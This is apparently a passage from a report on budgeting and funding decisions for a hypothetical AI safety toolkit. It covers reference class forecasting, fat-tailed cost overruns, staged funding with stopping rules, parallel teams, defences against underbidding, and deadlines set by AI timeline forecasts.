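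The 200 per cent is much higher than the 80 per cent average in the 2022 IT study. Part of the difference probably comes from the baseline, because the IT study measured from the later, final business case.

The Treasury then turns what is left of the uplift into contingency. In its worked example, a £100 million civil engineering project has an uplift of £66 million. Officials find a risk that would add £30 million if it happened, and spend £10 million to prevent it. The project now costs £110 million, and the contingency falls to £36 million. But subtracting the full £30 million is right only if the risk was certain to happen. The uplift is an average, and a £30 million risk with a one in three chance adds only £10 million to an average. The contingency should therefore have been £56 million, and a funder who follows the example will release too much of its reserve.

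The Treasury normally keeps the contingency out of the project's budget because the government insures itself. The Treasury uses the figure to judge how large a reserve the organisation needs.

NASA's rule is to budget projects at a 70 per cent joint confidence level. *Being Certain About Uncertainty*, by Prince and Smart, describes the procedure as of about 2018 for space projects with lifetime costs above $250 million. Analysts simulate the uncertainties in cost and schedule to produce many pairs of final cost and finishing date. A plan's joint confidence level is the share of pairs that meet both its budget and its date. An older NASA directive required a written justification for any budget below the 70 per cent level. Under the central mix of IT and nuclear projects, the toolkit needs a budget of about £87 million for a 70 per cent chance of covering its cost. A 70 per cent joint level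 needs at least that much, because the plan must also meet its date.

A simulation's accuracy depends on the ranges that analysts give it. According to Prince and Smart, between 12 and 15 per cent of NASA and defence projects more than double in cost, which is close to the 10.6 per cent in IT. Yet analysts usually describe each cost with a triangular distribution, which has a fixed maximum, and few of their results show a tail that long. One extreme project can account for most of a portfolio's overrun. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) reports that only three of NASA's 18 major projects in development had cost overruns in the past year, but the portfolio's cumulative overrun is nearly $4.7 billion, almost three-quarters of it from the Orion crew capsule.

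The Nunn-McCurdy law, which Congress passed in the 1980s, applies after approval. It sets limits on how far the unit cost of a major weapons programme can grow:

| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Equivalent scope shortfall on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | 23% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | 33% |

A critical breach can end the programme unless the department finds the root cause and restructures the work. The second threshold catches programmes that avoid the first by rebaselining. A programme that rebaselines whenever it has grown by 24 per cent still reaches the 50 per cent limit during its second round of growth.

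Under the central mix, the toolkit would have roughly a 28 per cent chance of exceeding £90 million if the funder kept paying. Because more than a quarter of programmes would reach this limit, it is a sensible trigger for a review but a poor one for automatic cancellation. A research funder with a fixed budget would never see the cost grow, so it needs the last column of the table, which is this report's own calculation and not part of the law. Such a funder could require a formal review as soon as the team expects to deliver less than two-thirds of the original scope.

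### Four responses to a fat tail

A larger contingency works well for ordinary overruns but badly for extreme ones. With a tail exponent *k* of 1.3, halving the remaining risk of exceeding the budget multiplies the budget by 2<sup>1/1.3</sup>, or 1.7, which is why the toolkit's IT forecast climbs so steeply above P90. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Flyvbjerg and Gardner accept that nobody can afford to budget for the far tail, and recommend finding and preventing the likely causes of extreme overruns. Pinto objects that nobody can say how much prevention is enough, or how far it should reduce the uplift.

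A funder with a fixed budget can still create a contingency by committing to less work. Ignoring the risk of cancellation, a funder who wants an 80 per cent chance of finishing everything for £60 million should accept a plan that the applicant estimates will cost about £32 million. Few applicants would win a competition with such a plan, so the funder has good reason to cut the scope itself.

**Staged funding with a stopping rule** attacks the tail directly. Suppose that a funder stops every IT project that reaches twice its estimate. Using the averages from the 2022 study, it would spend 1.1 times the estimate per project and finish 89 per cent of them, or about 1.2 times the estimate for each project finished. Without the rule, it would spend 1.8 times. The rule looks harsh on a project that is nearly done, but for a power law with an exponent above 1, the expected further cost of a project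 that has already reached *x* is

$$E[X - x \mid X > x] = \frac{x}{k-1}$$

and this grows as the project gets worse. At twice the estimate, with *k* at 1.3, half of the projects will finish for another 1.4 times the estimate or less, but the average further cost is 6.7 times. For the toolkit, that means a median of £84 million still to pay and a mean of £400 million.

**Smaller separable modules** limit how much of the programme one bad module can damage, provided that each has its own budget. They don't make the tail thinner, since small projects in the 2022 study had tails as heavy as those of large ones. If four modules each have an independent 70 per cent chance of success and are useful only together, the chance of getting anything useful is 24 per cent. If each is useful alone, the funder can expect 2.8 successes on average, and the chance of getting none is below 1 per cent. For example,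 a proof checker that works with existing languages is useful alone, but a user interface for a new language can't be used until that language exists.

Funding several parallel teams is expensive, but it reduces the risk of extreme overruns if the funder can stop the others once one team finishes. The chance that two independent teams both double in cost is 0.106², or 1.1 per cent. If the teams spend at the same rate, their total cost reaches ten times one team's estimate only if both exceed five times the estimate. The chance of that is about 0.1 per cent, compared with a 1.3 per cent chance that a single team reaches ten times its estimate. In an ordinary case, the funder spends nearly twice as much on two teams as on one.

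A second team adds less when both teams could fail for the same reason. If each team has an independent 40 per cent chance of success, funding two raises the chance of at least one success to 64 per cent. But suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that anybody can write a usable specification, and each team has an 80 per cent chance of success if somebody can. One team still has a 40 per cent chance, but two have only a 48 per cent chance of at least one success, and adding more teams cannot raise it above 50 per cent. Parallel teams are worth most when they try different approaches to the part that might be impossible.

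For a safety toolkit, I think funders should prioritise staging over the other three options, because it is the only one that gets cheaper as extreme overruns become more likely.

### Staged and single funding compared

An example with invented numbers shows the value of staging. A tool costs £60 million to build and has a 40 per cent chance of success. It would bring benefits of £120 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

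The funder can grant the whole £60 million at once, or it can grant £20 million, test a prototype, and release the other £40 million only if the prototype passes. Suppose 90 per cent of the attempts that would succeed pass the test, and 30 per cent of those that would fail also pass. With a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance of passing is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

| | Single grant | Two stages |
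|---|---|---|
| Chance of delivery | 40% | 36% |
| Expected spending | £60 million | £41.6 million |
| Expected benefit | £48 million | £43.2 million |
| Expected net benefit | −£12 million | +£1.6 million |

Staging turns a bad investment into a slightly good one, but the staged programme would also lose money if more than about 37 per cent of the doomed attempts passed the test. Staging would be a mistake if the tool were worth more than £460 million, because the test wrongly stops 4 per cent of attempts, and the value of those lost successes would then exceed the £18.4 million that the funder expects to save.

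The stopping rule should compare future costs with future benefits. The Treasury tells officials to ignore sunk costs, meaning past spending they can't recover. After a pass, the chance of success is 0.36 ÷ 0.54, or 67 per cent, so the expected benefit of continuing is £80 million. If the expected cost of the second stage rises from £40 million to £70 million, the total will be £90 million, a 50 per cent overrun, but the funder should still continue. If it rises to £85 million, the funder should stop, because the remaining cost would exceed the expected benefit.

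Funders find stopping easier to accept in advance than at the time, so they should write the stopping rule into the award. They should also have outsiders judge the test, as DARPA did with its red team, because a team whose funding depends on a milestone will naturally propose one it can meet. ARIA dropped its machine-learning work before spending the £18 million, which shows that a funder can stop early, although ARIA had no published rule for doing so.

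### What the method can cost

The most serious evidence against using these forecasts to choose projects comes from a study of dams. *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting* (Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan, 2022) examines what would have happened if the World Bank had used the method on 57 hydropower projects built between 1975 and 2015. The method would have blocked some dams whose costs turned out to exceed their benefits, but also some that proved worthwhile, and the benefits lost would have been larger than the losses avoided.

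The dams had ordinary overruns. *The Economic Performance of Hydropower Dams Supported by the World Bank Group* (Baurzhan, Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams, 2021) reports that 70 per cent of them went over budget and more than 80 per cent were late, yet the portfolio's net benefits exceeded half a trillion dollars. Planners had misjudged both costs and benefits, but Jenkins and colleagues found that errors in a dam's estimated net value were strongly correlated with errors in its benefits and only weakly with errors in its costs. Correcting only the cost estimates would therefore have left the more important error in place.

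In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) tested the economist Albert Hirschman's 1967 argument that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them, so ignorance gets good projects started. In their sample, 75 per cent of the dams did better than expected. The Chukha dam in Bhutan overran its budget by 159 per cent in real terms because of unforeseen geology, but was still worth more than it cost. Flyvbjerg had found the opposite pattern in 2,062 infrastructure projects, while Ika's reply, based on 161 World Bank projects, supported Hirschman.

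These results show that funders should use past results to correct forecasts of benefits too, whether that means raising or lowering them. The Green Book assumes that planners overstate benefits, and correcting for that would have made the decisions on most of these dams worse. The results don't show that funders are better off with bad forecasts, because the 57 dams are only those with enough data, all of them were completed, and electricity in a growing economy may be unusually likely to exceed its expected value. Nobody seems to have compared the expected and actual benefits of AI safety tools.

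A second mistake is to choose projects by their P80 cost instead of their expected cost. The P80 is useful for setting a reserve. In the class of 355 rail projects, the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.3 and the P80 was 1.6, so a railway whose benefits are 1.45 times its estimated cost is worth building on average but would be rejected at P80. In IT, using the P80 could approve projects whose expected cost exceeds their benefits, because extreme overruns pull the mean (1.8) above the P80 (1.4).

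The method may also fail to improve the estimate, as it did in the Danish project that Themsen followed. One project can't establish how often this happens, but it points to a weakness in the method. Because an uplift multiplies the original estimate, errors in that estimate carry through to the forecast.

Sponsors can exploit that weakness. Suppose a sponsor wants a project to appear to cost £100 million and knows that the funder will add 57 per cent. The sponsor can submit an estimate of £64 million, which the uplift raises to almost exactly £100 million, so the correction achieves nothing. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this. They also doubt that politicians will accept the full uplift for rail, and ask whether a compromise of 20 or 30 per cent would be too small to cover the risk but large enough to encourage slack.

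There is some evidence that the British mandate worked. *Enhancing Decision Accuracy in DoD Acquisition* (Ellis, 2026), a master's thesis, reports a finding by Park that budget overruns fell from 38 to 5 per cent after the government required the method. More accurate budgets are worth having, but these figures can't show that the projects were better run, because raising every budget by 31 per cent would produce the same fall even if no project became cheaper.

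Several safeguards make gaming harder:

- An independent estimator can cost the work from the promised scope without seeing the sponsor's figure. This is the most direct defence, because the uplift then no longer multiplies a number the sponsor chose.
- The funder can publish the cost, dates and scope at approval and keep them visible after any rebaselining. Low estimates then show up as overruns under the sponsor's name.
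- The funder can recalculate the uplift regularly from its own results. If applicants start to shave their estimates, the next uplift will be larger, though honest applicants will pay for it too.
- Keeping the contingency out of the project's budget means that a sponsor who bids £64 million gets £64 million. Underbidding is less attractive when the extra money requires a separate request and an explanation.

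None of these is much use for a first programme with no record behind it, except the independent estimate.

### Why a likely overrun is not enough to refuse

A rule against funding projects that are likely to overrun would have rejected the Hubble Space Telescope. Its development cost grew by 274 per cent, and it launched with a flawed mirror in 1990 instead of 1983. Prince and Smart call it a failure as an example of large-project management, but also a great scientific achievement.

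The Treasury's guidance is not entirely consistent here. Its optimism-bias document advises officials to withhold or qualify approval if the likely bias remains high. The newer Green Book tells them not to reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold, since many benefits, such as national security, have no price. It recommends using a switching value instead, the point at which the decision would change. With a 40 per cent chance of full delivery for £60 million, the toolkit must be worth at least £150 million to justify funding if partial delivery is worthless. Officials can usually judge whether £150 million is plausible, even if they cannot put a price on a safer AI system.

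The funder also has to compare the programme with its alternatives. A proposal with a 90 per cent chance of delivering something worth £75 million has an expected benefit of £67.5 million. One with a 40 per cent chance of delivering something worth £200 million has an expected benefit of £80 million. If both cost the same, the second is the better choice, even though it will probably fail to deliver.

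### A tool that loses its value after a deadline

In an official appraisal, delay normally reduces the value of a benefit only slightly. At the Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives ten months late loses about 3 per cent of its value. That reduction is far too small for a tool that has to be ready before AI systems reach some level of ability, and how much larger it should be depends on when they reach it.

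Forecasts of that date differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median superforecaster said 2047. The two milestones differ, but either could plausibly be a deadline for a safety tool.

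Suppose a funder approves a programme in December 2026 and the tool is worthless once the milestone arrives. The middle of the first forecast's range gives an even chance that the milestone arrives within 13 months, and the second forecast gives an even chance that it arrives within about 282 months. By the same formula as for tools overtaken by better AI, the chance that a tool delivered after *t* months is in time is 2<sup>−*t*/13</sup> on the first forecast and 2<sup>−*t*/282</sup> on the second. A ten-month delay reduces the tool's expected value by 41 per cent on the first forecast and 2.4 per cent on the second.

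Now compare the toolkit programme, at its typical forecast of 52 months, with a small module that would take 15. The benefits and the module's figures are invented:

| | Toolkit programme | Small module |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £60 million | £15 million |
| Chance of success | 40% | 60% |
| Value if in time | £300 million | £60 million |
| Chance of being in time, short forecast | 6% | 45% |
| Chance of being in time, long forecast | 88% | 96% |
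| Expected net benefit, short forecast | −£52.5 million | +£1.2 million |
| Expected net benefit, long forecast | +£45.6 million | +£19.7 million |

The toolkit is the better choice if the long forecast is right, but it loses nearly all its value if the short one is. A funder who can afford only the toolkit or the module should choose the module once it puts more than about a one in three chance on the short forecast. Finishing the toolkit on time, at 42 months, would hardly help, because it would still have only an 11 per cent chance of beating the deadline under the short forecast.

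Two assumptions count against the toolkit. If AI does improve that fast, the programme's own work should take less than 52 months, though consultation and review would still take time. Some tools also keep their value. A proof checker, for example, may be more useful after the milestone than before it. On the short forecast, the toolkit breaks even if it keeps about 47 per cent of its value after the deadline.

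The funder can pay for the module in December 2026 without settling the argument about AI timelines, then decide on the toolkit in March 2028, when it will know whether the milestone arrived before 2028. Waiting those 15 months reduces the toolkit's expected benefit by about £4 million if the long forecast is right, and avoids an expected loss of more than £50 million if the short one is right.
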